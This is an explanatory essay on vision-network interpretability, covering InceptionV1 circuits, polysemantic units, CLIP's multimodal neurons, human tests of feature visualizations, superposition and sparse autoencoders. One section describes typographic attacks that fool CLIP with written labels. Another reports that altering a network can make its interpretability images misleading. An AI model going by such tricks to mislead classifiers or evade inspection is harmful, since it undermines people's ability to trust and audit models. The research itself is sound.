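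The weights explain how the unit works. Layer 3a contains simpler curve detectors, and a five-by-five grid of weights links each of them to each unit in 3b. If the two units prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The 3b unit is therefore active when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one, and pieces that bend the other way suppress it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same project built artificial curve units by setting weights by hand, and these approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. Building a working copy helps check the explanation, because a copy that lacked something essential would probably behave differently, while the same omission in a verbal description could easily go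 unnoticed.

Together, these tests leave little doubt that curves activate the units, though Olah and colleagues accepted that the units might also respond to a second, rare subject. The work took months instead of the week they had planned, and covered ten units out of thousands. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same layers and found that some units nobody had been able to interpret contribute to interpretable features.

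### From fur and eyes to a dog's head

The group also sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families, though they called some of the families categories of convenience and looked at many units for only a few minutes. The survey still shows where some animal parts first appear. In layer 3a, the network combines early curve and circle detectors into units for small circles and eyes. In layer 3b, it combines simple fur detectors into units for fur that parts like hair on a person's head. Layer 3b also has crude detectors for very small heads. Network Dissection matched unit 372 in that layer most closely with cats, but it looked to the group like a detector for whiskers that point left.

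The best-known circuit in *Zoom In* uses such parts to recognise dogs' heads. Detailed head detectors are especially useful for classifying ImageNet's many breeds, and dogs in photographs face both ways. InceptionV1 has separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right, rather than a simple detector that responds to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. The circuit spans four layers, and over three of them the two sets of units run in parallel as mirror images. At each step, each set has negative weights to the other. The network then combines the two sets in units that respond to a head facing either way.

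A simplified example with made-up numbers shows what the negative weights do. Suppose the left-facing unit subtracts the evidence for a right-facing head from the evidence for a left-facing one, and the right-facing unit does the reverse subtraction. Both then apply the ReLU, and a final unit adds the two results.

| Picture | Evidence for left, right | Left-facing unit | Right-facing unit | Final unit |
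|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 8, 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Head facing right | 3, 8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Jumble with strong evidence for both | 8, 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both heads produce some evidence for the wrong direction, because an eye or a patch of fur looks much the same in either. The subtraction removes that evidence. The final unit responds alike to heads facing either way but doesn't respond to the jumble, even though the jumble contains more evidence in total. Olah and colleagues compared this to the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true.

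The weights also depend on position. When combining a head with a neck, for example, the left-facing and right-facing units respond to a head on opposite sides of the neck. In the last step, the area where a head can activate the final unit extends from the centre in a different direction for each set, so the snouts end up at the same point. Eyes, fur and other parts also reach the final units by more direct routes, so the two parallel paths are only part of the explanation.

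A circuit like this leads to predictions that a label such as "dog head" does not. If the account is right, removing a right-facing unit should mainly affect how the network classifies animals that face right. The group later reported that removing the unit for a right-facing head and neck made the network misclassify animals facing right, which is consistent with the role the weights had suggested.

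### Floppy ears and Labradors

*Zoom In* describes a dog's head as assembled from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and mentions floppy-ear detectors as typical of the later layers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* covers ears more fully, reporting that InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ slightly in how droopy and how long the ears are and in what surrounds them. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used these detectors to warn about naming units in words, since "floppy ear" fits them all and hides their differences. They paired each unit with an optimised image instead.

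For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, they also estimated how much each channel in a layer had contributed to each of the 1,000 class scores. The estimate is the channel's activation multiplied by the rate at which the score rises with that activation. If an ear channel has an activation of 5, and each further unit would add 0.2 to the score for "Labrador retriever", its estimated contribution is 1. By this measure, a floppy-ear detector helped the network classify the photograph as a Labrador. The researchers could also see that the detector was responding to the part of the picture with the ear.

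This is the clearest case in the group's work of an unlabeled part serving as evidence for a label, but the evidence is weaker than that for heads. The calculation assumes that the score rises at a constant rate as the activation changes, which is only approximately true when several layers lie in between. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues noted that recent research had found many methods of this type unreliable. They also examined individual photographs, and did not measure how many floppy ears the units miss or what else activates them. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had tested AlexNet's filters in this way for cats' ears, and the best filter did poorly. The article describes no matching detector for pointed ears, so the example of a pointed-ear unit that separates huskies from other breeds remains hypothetical.

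### Cat faces, car fronts and cat legs

Some units had no single clear subject. The most famous is unit 55 of layer 4e, or 4e:55, whose optimised images showed cats, foxes and cars. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and two colleagues counted it among units that represent strange mixtures of ideas, and suggested that single units may not be the right thing to study. The 2018 article introduced the word "poly-semantic" for such units. *Zoom In* later listed cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs as the things that activated 4e:55.

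A unit like this could detect several separate things, any one of which is enough to activate it, or a single property they share that people overlook. Olah and colleagues firmly chose the first explanation for 4e:55. They wrote that the optimised images showed that it detected the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

The same group explained its reasoning in a footnote to a later article on the network CLIP. Cat eyes and car headlights might look alike, so a unit that detects pairs of round, shiny things could respond to both, but it would not respond to whiskers or the corners of a car's bodywork. The optimised images contained a complete and coherent cat's head and, separately, the chrome and corners of a car. Since the program adds whatever raises the unit's activation, the group concluded that the unit computes "cat or car".

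The images are good evidence that details specific to cats and details specific to cars both help to activate the unit. They are weaker evidence that the unit responds to nothing that cats and cars share. A unit could respond to a shape found in both and also to the whiskers that usually come with it. Cammarata and colleagues addressed a similar doubt about angles in the curve study by drawing the angles. The equivalent test for 4e:55 would be to draw the suspected shared shape without a cat or a car. The published case for a mixture rested on optimised images and photographs, and an explanation from October 2026, that the unit detects a V shape found in both cats and cars, has reopened the question.

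Olah and colleagues called the unit that responds to dogs' heads facing left or right multifaceted, because its two cases are versions of one thing. A polysemantic unit, such as the one for cat faces and car fronts, responds to unrelated things. The weights alone aren't enough to tell which word applies, since both units combine separate inputs in a similar way. Someone has to judge whether the cases belong together, and a person who knew of a link between cat faces and car fronts might judge differently.

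*Zoom In* gives a second reason to believe in mixtures, based on a circuit for cars. Layer 4c has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Its strong connections lead to a number of units in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than to the similar or better car detector one would expect. If the network were simply bad at distinguishing cars from dogs, it would not have had a clean car detector in the first place. Olah and colleagues concluded that the mixing was "in some sense, deliberate".

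They explained this mixing as a way for the network to save units. A photograph rarely shows both a car and a dog's head, so later layers can usually distinguish the two from the overall pattern of activity. They called this superposition, and other researchers later developed a mathematical theory of it. The car circuit supports the idea that networks mix features they could have kept separate. It doesn't directly explain 4e:55, because that unit is in a different layer and the essay doesn't trace its cat and car inputs in the same way.

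Polysemantic units were a serious problem for the project. If a unit that responds to five subjects connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and a researcher can't tell which ones matter. The group hoped it might be possible to "unfold" a network into one with a separate unit for each feature, or to train networks without such mixtures. Five years later, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still gave the number of polysemantic units as the reason earlier work on circuits had been less effective in the later layers.

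### Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and writing

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learns from images and their captions on the internet instead of from a fixed list of classes. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training adjusts both parts so that the numbers for an image match those for its own caption better than those for other captions. To do this well, the image part has to learn to recognize much of what people write about, including celebrities, places and moods.

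In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues examined the units in the image part of CLIP. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found a unit for Spider-Man while looking through the photographs that activated each unit most. Goh and colleagues compared it with the Halle Berry cell that Quian Quiroga and colleagues had found in a patient's brain, and with a unit for people in InceptionV1.

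| | Halle Berry cell | CLIP unit 244 | InceptionV1 unit 483 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Halle Berry, also in costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | Human faces |
| Drawings | Halle Berry | Spider-Man, and spider-themed icons | No significant response |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and others | No significant response |

The researchers called such units multimodal. The words in the table appear in images, such as a photograph of a sign, so the image part has learned to recognize written words. As with Halle Berry's name, visual resemblance can hardly explain the response to words. The captions are a better explanation, since people write "Spider-Man" under all kinds of pictures related to him. Unlike a floppy ear in ImageNet, then, Spider-Man was mentioned in the training text. The surprising part is that the network gathered the different forms in one unit.

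Goh and colleagues studied what each unit responds to using optimised images, the photographs that activated it most, and a new test in which they printed English words as images and recorded which ones activated it most. They found units for emotions, seasons, art styles, colours, religions and regions of the world. The unit for yellow also responds to the printed words "banana" and "lemon". A region unit may respond to the names of countries, to local buildings and clothing, and to the right part of an unlabelled world map. Goh and colleagues compared such units to topics, and warned that calling them "concept neurons" could encourage people to read too much into them. The Spider-Man unit, for instance, also responds to heroes and villains from the films.

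For a few units, they sorted hundreds of images by hand without seeing the activations. They sorted about 650 images for a unit that responds to Donald Trump, and over 90 per cent of those with an activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to him. Photographs of people close to him, such as Mike Pence, activated the unit less strongly. In the same test of a unit for East Africa, the strongest activations came from things such as flags and country names, but the much more common medium ones seemed to be mostly about the ethnicity of the people in the picture. OpenAI was worried about some units' associations, such as one between the Middle East and terrorism.

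The famous examples could have been exceptions, so Goh and colleagues also classified a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer of one CLIP model. They judged 76 per cent interpretable and 18 per cent polysemantic, and could not yet make sense of the other 6 per cent. With only 50 units, the true interpretable share could be anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent. The researchers made these judgements themselves, from the same kinds of pictures they had used to find the units.

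Some of the polysemantic units responded to oddly linked subjects. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first letters. Goh and colleagues called such units "conjoined". They suggested that the subjects overlap in one superficial respect, here the spelling, but otherwise diverge. The overlap might be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart. They had not ruled out coincidence, since any two subjects so varied may overlap somewhere. A conjoined unit lies between a detector for one shared property and a true mixture, a possibility the earlier discussion of 4e:55 had not considered. The footnote about 4e:55 appears in the same passage, but they still took that unit to be a true mixture.

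Many themes have no unit of their own. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of units. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph comes from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood. The researchers looked for a San Francisco unit but did not find one, and they could not break the response down into units for simpler ideas such as "California" and "city". The information had to be somewhere in the activations, but examining one unit at a time did not reveal it. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) later reported multimodal units in a language model that had learned only from text before researchers connected it to images.

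### Written labels that override the picture

To test whether the themes are useful for recognising objects, Goh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that named ImageNet classes from weighted sums of CLIP's units, using only three units per class on average. The correct class was among its five best guesses for 56.4 per cent of the images, which is poor by modern standards but remarkable for so few units. The classifier also learned weights that made sense, such as counting a unit for dogs in general as evidence for Siberian huskies, papillons and cocker spaniels.

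A unit that responds in the same way to a thing and to its written name can also cause mistakes. Goh and colleagues put the word "iPod" eight times on a photograph of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was using text in images to classify them and proposed looking into such "typographic attacks". Chelsea Voss confirmed that they worked, including outside the laboratory. According to OpenAI, a handwritten note in the photograph is often enough.

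One version of the attack involved CLIP's unit 1330, which responds to finance, including pictures of piggy banks and the characters "$$$". When the researchers added dollar signs to a picture of a dog, the unit became active and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. This suggests that the network uses the finance unit to recognise piggy banks. Switching off that unit alone would be a more direct test, because writing on a picture also changes the activations of many other units.

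## 2021 to 2026: can people tell from the pictures what a unit does?

The researchers who found units for curves, floppy ears and Spider-Man mostly relied on their own judgment of the pictures. A group based mainly in Tübingen, Germany, began testing the pictures on other people. If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen the picture should be able to predict how the unit responds to a new image.

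### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used a forced-choice task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each trial tests one channel of InceptionV1. The participant sees nine images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. Two new photographs appear between them, one from each end of the channel's range, and the participant picks the one that activates it more. Participants don't have to describe the feature, and guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

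Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with images optimised by Olah and colleagues' method, and in 92 per cent with ImageNet photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without example images, their accuracy was close to chance.

These accuracies overstate how often participants knew the answer, because a guess between two photographs is right half the time. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 82 per cent then corresponds to knowing the answer in 64 per cent of trials, and 92 per cent corresponds to knowing it in 84 per cent. The optimised images clearly helped, but participants still guessed in about a third of the trials, even though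 the two photographs came from opposite extremes.

In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 91 per cent for photographs and 72 per cent for optimised images. Experts on neural networks did no better than other people. Units that looked especially clear in published work were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

The photographs had an advantage because the new images were also photographs. A participant could therefore match one dog picture to another without knowing whether the unit responds to the ears, the fur or the grass. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but a correct choice doesn't show that the participant knows which part of the picture the unit responds to.

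### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues had argued that optimisation separates the causes of a response from things that only accompany them. For example, photographs of dogs nearly always show eyes and faces together, while an optimised image might show only an eye. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether this helps people understand what causes a unit to respond.

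They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where it kept the activation as high as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knew that the unit responded to ears would choose the copy with the ears still visible.

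Fifty people took part in each of five conditions. Those who saw optimised images were right in 67 per cent of trials. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch were right in 66 or 67 per cent. People who saw no example images still reached 60 per cent. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63 per cent.

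Optimised images and photographs therefore each improved accuracy by about seven points. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the small gain, since the two lead researchers, who had designed the task, scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. But the square covered about a sixth of the image, so it could rarely separate an eye from the face around it. One unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black was easy, while accuracy for most units was close to chance or just above it. The experiment provides no evidence that optimised images isolate causes better than photographs do, although a finer test might find an advantage for some units.

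### Larger networks and weaker activations

Larger networks might be easier to understand, because having more units reduces the need to store several features in the same one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the forced-choice task on nine networks. These ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million adjustable weights, to a network with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

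With photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. The networks' own classification accuracy ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, but people did not understand the units in the more accurate networks any better.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by taking the two new photographs from less extreme points in the unit's range, starting with the 99th percentile, instead of from its extremes. An image at that point still activates the unit strongly, although 500 images in a collection of 50,000 would activate it more. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as examples and fell almost to chance with optimised images. It dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, which the researchers tested only with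 photographs as examples. Units that were easy at the extremes were not necessarily easy at weaker activations.

Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the two photographs now differ less in how strongly they activate the unit. The task might also be unfair if weaker activations have a different cause, as in a unit that responds strongly to cats and moderately to cars. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by plotting the activations, and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate bump for the strongest images. They concluded that the stronger and weaker activations probably reflected the same kind of behaviour.

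That check can miss a mixture. In the earlier toy example, the activations for cats and cars overlap so much that together they show no second bump. But if a unit also responds moderately to cars, pictures that show only cats fail to explain what it does, and a low score is correct.

### Guessing by elimination

Another weakness of the forced-choice task is that participants can answer correctly without knowing what the unit detects. If the weakly activating examples show corn and so does one of the two new photographs, a participant can choose the other one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images reveal almost nothing about the unit, so participants should have been right half the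 time.

They did better than that, with an accuracy of 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 80 per cent. ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32's is about 27 points above, which reverses their order.

The reversal depends on how the comparison accounts for the baseline. ResNet-50 had only 40 points left to gain above its baseline, and the pictures added 23 of them, or about 57 per cent. The share for ViT-B/32 is almost the same. The control experiment shows that small differences between networks in this task mean little, but not which of the two networks is easier to understand.

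The criticism is less of a problem for the comparison between photographs and optimised images. Borowski and colleagues also tested people who saw just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they could not use the latter to eliminate answers. People still did better with photographs (73 per cent correct) than with optimised images (64 per cent).

### Pointing and describing

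Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. For each feature, participants first saw an optimised image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and maps of where in the photographs it was active. In one task, they then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to appear. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

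Single units often respond to several things, so the features were instead directions that sparse autoencoders found in six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with captions. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

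| Median score | Pointing (0 to 100) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

"Agreement" measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, according to a language model. Colin and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how well each description matched the relevant parts of the photographs. Both networks trained on labels again did better than the foundation models.

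People's confidence did not reliably reflect their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement. This is a reason for caution about earlier studies in which researchers decided for themselves whether a unit was interpretable.

The pointing score is 0 for a click on the spot with the weakest activation, 50 for a spot with average activation and 100 for the spot with the strongest. Colin and colleagues treat 50 as chance, but a random click usually scores less. If a feature is active in only a small area, activation might be below average in 80 per cent of the image. A random click would then score 35 on average, so the chance level still varies between features.

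This lowers the scores of concentrated features, yet models with concentrated features did best, so it doesn't explain the main pattern. The correlation between concentration and the pointing score was 0.91 across the six models. A feature that is active on one ear gives people something more definite to find than one that is active over half a scene.

None of the three measures of understanding correlated significantly with ImageNet accuracy, and for pointing the correlation was −0.48. The more capable models were not easier to understand, but with only six models, even a fairly strong relationship could fail to reach significance, so the study can't show that capability and interpretability are unrelated. The tests covered only the final layer that each model uses to represent an image, and mostly models of one size.

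### How a network responds to optimised images

People may find optimised images less useful partly because the network responds to them differently than to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) compared the activations that the two kinds of image cause in an ordinary InceptionV1. They used output units because each has a known subject. If an optimised image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should also activate the earlier layers in a similar way to photographs of cats.

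For each layer, they ranked the activations from weakest to strongest and calculated the correlation between the rankings for two images. They then rescaled the correlations so that the average was 1 for photographs of the same class and 0 for photographs of different classes. Suppose the raw correlations in some layer are 0.5 for two cats, 0.3 for a cat and a pizza, and 0.32 for a cat and an optimised cat. The optimised image then scores (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

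In the first two thirds of the network's layers, optimised images scored close to 0. Their activations resembled those for photographs of the same class about as little as activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accepted that an optimised image might have unusual colours or textures, but argued that its activations should at least match those for natural photographs in the layers that respond to parts of objects. They concluded that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural ones.

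That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The rankings include every position and channel in a layer, so an image with cat heads all over it will differ from a photograph partly because of its layout. The test also covered only ten classes and no hidden units, and optimised images of hidden units did help people in the forced-choice task. The paper's more modest recommendation, that researchers use optimised images to form ideas about a unit and other evidence to confirm them, is well supported. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can alter a network can make its optimised images misleading while barely changing how it classifies photographs.

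### Different units with the same extremes

Even a perfect optimised image shows only what activates a unit most. Suppose the activations of two units depend only on how much of an ear is visible.

| Activation | No ear | Half an ear | Whole ear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Unit B | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Unit A starts to respond only when more than half the ear is visible, while unit B reaches its maximum at half. Both units have an activation of 0 for a picture without an ear and 10 for a picture of a whole ear. From these two pictures alone, the best prediction for half an ear is 5, which is wrong by 5 for both units. Any other prediction is further off for one of them.

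Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same lowest and highest activations, on the same images, that differs so much elsewhere that no method of predicting activations from these extremes can be reliable for both. In the worst case, the prediction is no better than always choosing the midpoint. The extremes don't even guarantee that someone can tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest. The main exceptions are trivial, such as a unit whose activation never changes, or one with a linear response to a single input.

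The argument also applies to a handful of the most strongly activating photographs, since two units can share their top ten and differ on everything else. But the argument doesn't show how often trained networks contain such misleading units. Borowski and colleagues' participants were right about trained units far more often than chance. Geirhos and colleagues left open whether training tends to produce units that are easy to predict. In InceptionV1, they found a modest correlation between how well people understood a unit and how consistent the gradient's direction was at the start of optimisation, which suggests that simpler units may be easier to understand.

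### What a description of a unit has to predict

A description such as "responds to ears" is useful if it predicts activations on images that played no part in finding it. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a simple measure of this, called explanation utility:

share of correct predictions with the explanation − share of correct predictions without it.

For the optimised images in the occlusion experiment, this is 67 − 60 = 7 percentage points. Subtracting the second term matters because people can often guess a unit's response from the new image alone.

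The choice of test images matters just as much. Suppose someone calls a unit an ear detector, then tests it on 10,000 new photographs, with these hypothetical results.

| Activation | Average | Photographs | Share showing an ear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 | 25 | 20 | 95% |
| 10 to 20 | 14 | 180 | 60% |
| Above 0, below 10 | 4 | 1,800 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 8,000 | 10% |

Of the 20 photographs that activate the unit most, 19 show an ear. But photographs with ears account for only 3,787 of the unit's total activation of 10,220 over all the photographs, or 37 per cent. Of the 1,377 photographs that show an ear, 800 don't activate the unit at all. As with the monarch unit in AlexNet, the description fits the strongest responses but misses most of what the unit does. Top examples can also mislead researchers studying language models, as an illusion found in BERT showed.

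The test therefore has to include images that produce strong, moderate and zero activations. Strong activations are so rare that a random sample might miss them, so researchers can draw a fixed number of images from each activation range and then weight the results by how common each range is. Weak activations may affect later layers less than strong ones, but only an experiment on the network can establish that.

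A description should also predict what happens when someone changes an image. If the unit detects ears, covering the ears should lower its activation much more than covering an equally large patch of fur, and adding ears to another animal should raise it. Random photographs will rarely rule out an alternative description such as "pointed shapes on top of something round", so the test also needs images that fit only one of the two descriptions, such as a ball with a paper cone on top.

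## 2022 to 2026: superposition, and the search for concepts in directions instead of units

In 2020, superposition was only a proposed explanation for units that respond to unrelated subjects. The idea was that a network might store more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. In 2022, experiments showed that very small networks do this when features are rare enough. If large networks do it too, many features have no unit of their own, and examining units one at a time would miss them. Researchers therefore began to look for directions instead.

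### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on made-up data. They had invented the features in the data, so they knew exactly which ones existed. Nobody knows this for InceptionV1. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, an AI company that Olah had joined.

Each input x is a list of n features. A feature has the value 0 with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to restore the original:

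h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and that column is the feature's direction. The output for a feature is the overlap between h and the feature's direction, plus a constant b, with negative results set to zero. Training lowers the loss

L = sum over all inputs and features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers gave to feature i.

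In an example with five features and two dimensions, the feature directions have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31. Directions two corners apart differ by 144 degrees and overlap by −0.81. The outputs below assume that b is 0 and that every feature present has the value 1.

| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Squared error |
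|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 1.69 |

When only feature 1 is present, the ReLU removes both overlaps of −0.81 and leaves two weak false signals. When features 1 and 3 are present, they nearly cancel each other, and the strongest output is for feature 2, which is absent.

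The network could instead give two features a dimension each and output a constant average for the other three. If each feature is present 5 per cent of the time, the expected squared error is 0.14 for this arrangement and 0.06 for the pentagon. If each is present half the time, the error is 0.75 for this arrangement and 1.18 for the pentagon. The pentagon is better only when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together and interfere with each other.

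The trained networks followed this pattern. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important ones. At a sparsity of 80 per cent it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. Opposite directions overlap by −1, so the ReLU removes the interference unless both features are present. A version of the network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

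Training can also remove much of the weak interference. If all five directions are 20 per cent longer and b is −0.45, a single feature with the value 1 produces an output of 1 and no false signals. However, weaker features come out too weak, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.28.

A real layer has many more dimensions than the pentagon's two. In the 832 dimensions of layer 4e, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.035 in magnitude, roughly a ninth of the overlap between neighbours in the pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues used a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to argue that the number of features a network can recover grows only in proportion to its number of dimensions. The proportion is larger when the features are sparser.

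Which features share space depends on which ones occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that always occur together, as an animal's fur, ears and eyes might, and to let features that never occur together interfere. If so, an ear and an eye should rarely share a direction, while a dog's head and a car might. When there was too little space for two features that occur together, the network sometimes stored only their sum, so a direction for "ears and fur" could also result from a lack of space.

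### From overlapping directions to mixed units

In the pentagon network, the hidden layer h has no ReLU of its own. Rotating its two dimensions doesn't change the output as long as the weights rotate too, so nothing makes features line up with individual units. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, and many units then each represented a single feature. As features became sparser, more units became polysemantic, and the same network could contain both single-feature and polysemantic units.

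They also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature instead of reproducing the feature itself. A network with only 40 hidden units could do this approximately for 100 features, using units that mixed features. Many units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a unit would seem to respond to just one feature if someone examined only its strongest activations, and many units in real networks also look this way.

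Several outside researchers, at DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, reproduced the main results. But the experiments show only what networks can do with features that are independent, sparse and known in advance. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and thought the pentagons and other regular shapes might be peculiar to the toy model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used the same small network to test a different method of taking networks apart, because the correct answer is known.

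### Other explanations for mixed units

That some units respond to several seemingly unrelated things is an observation. Superposition is one possible explanation, and researchers already had others before 2026.

The simplest possibility is that features do not line up with units, even though there are enough units for every feature. The earlier example of ear and wheel features rotated by 45 degrees is one such case, with two features in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a code can spread every feature over every unit without superposition. The ReLU somewhat favors aligning features with units, but training may not fully align them.

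Mixed units might also be accidents of training. If a unit's random starting weights make it respond to two features, gradient descent may strengthen both responses, even when another unit is available to represent one of the features. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer reported making small networks monosemantic by changing how training started and proceeded. In at least some cases this did not seem to increase the loss, which is hard to explain if the mixing was necessary to save space. Elhage and colleagues, however, could remove superposition from their own networks only with a higher loss. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research found that the amount of mixing in the toy model also varied with the activation function, the step that the ReLU performs.

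Alternatively, the unit might detect a single property that people overlook, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had suggested for their filter that responds to wheels, legs and paws. The same could be true of 4e:55, the unit that responds to cats and cars.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the layer is rotated, rotating it back is enough. If the mixture is an accident, training from a different starting point might remove it. If the unit detects an overlooked property, separating its responses into "cat" and "car" would hide what it does. Only superposition requires listing more directions than there are units.

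### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder learns such a list, called a dictionary, from a layer's activations while the original network's weights stay fixed. Training has four steps.

1. Run many images through the original network and record the layer's activations x at many positions.
2. For each entry i in the dictionary, compute a weighted sum of x, add a constant and apply a ReLU. The result fᵢ is the estimated amount of that entry's direction dᵢ in x.
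3. Rebuild the activations as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
4. Compute the loss and adjust all the weights, constants and directions to lower it.

The standard loss, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives it, is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations, and the second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the amounts of all the directions in the dictionary. Suppose a layer has two units with activations of 6 and 8, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The first two directions together rebuild the activations exactly with amounts of 6 and 8, for a penalty of 14λ. The third direction alone also rebuilds them exactly, with an amount of 10, for a penalty of 10λ. Over millions of activations, the penalty therefore favours directions that each account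 for a recurring pattern.

The penalty also makes the amounts too small. With λ = 1, the loss in this example is lowest at 9.5 instead of 10. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest amounts for each x. In every version, researchers choose the size of the dictionary and either λ or k.

This procedure does not label the directions, so researchers have to interpret each one with photographs and optimised images, as they did with units, and they can make the same mistakes.

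### Missing curve detectors

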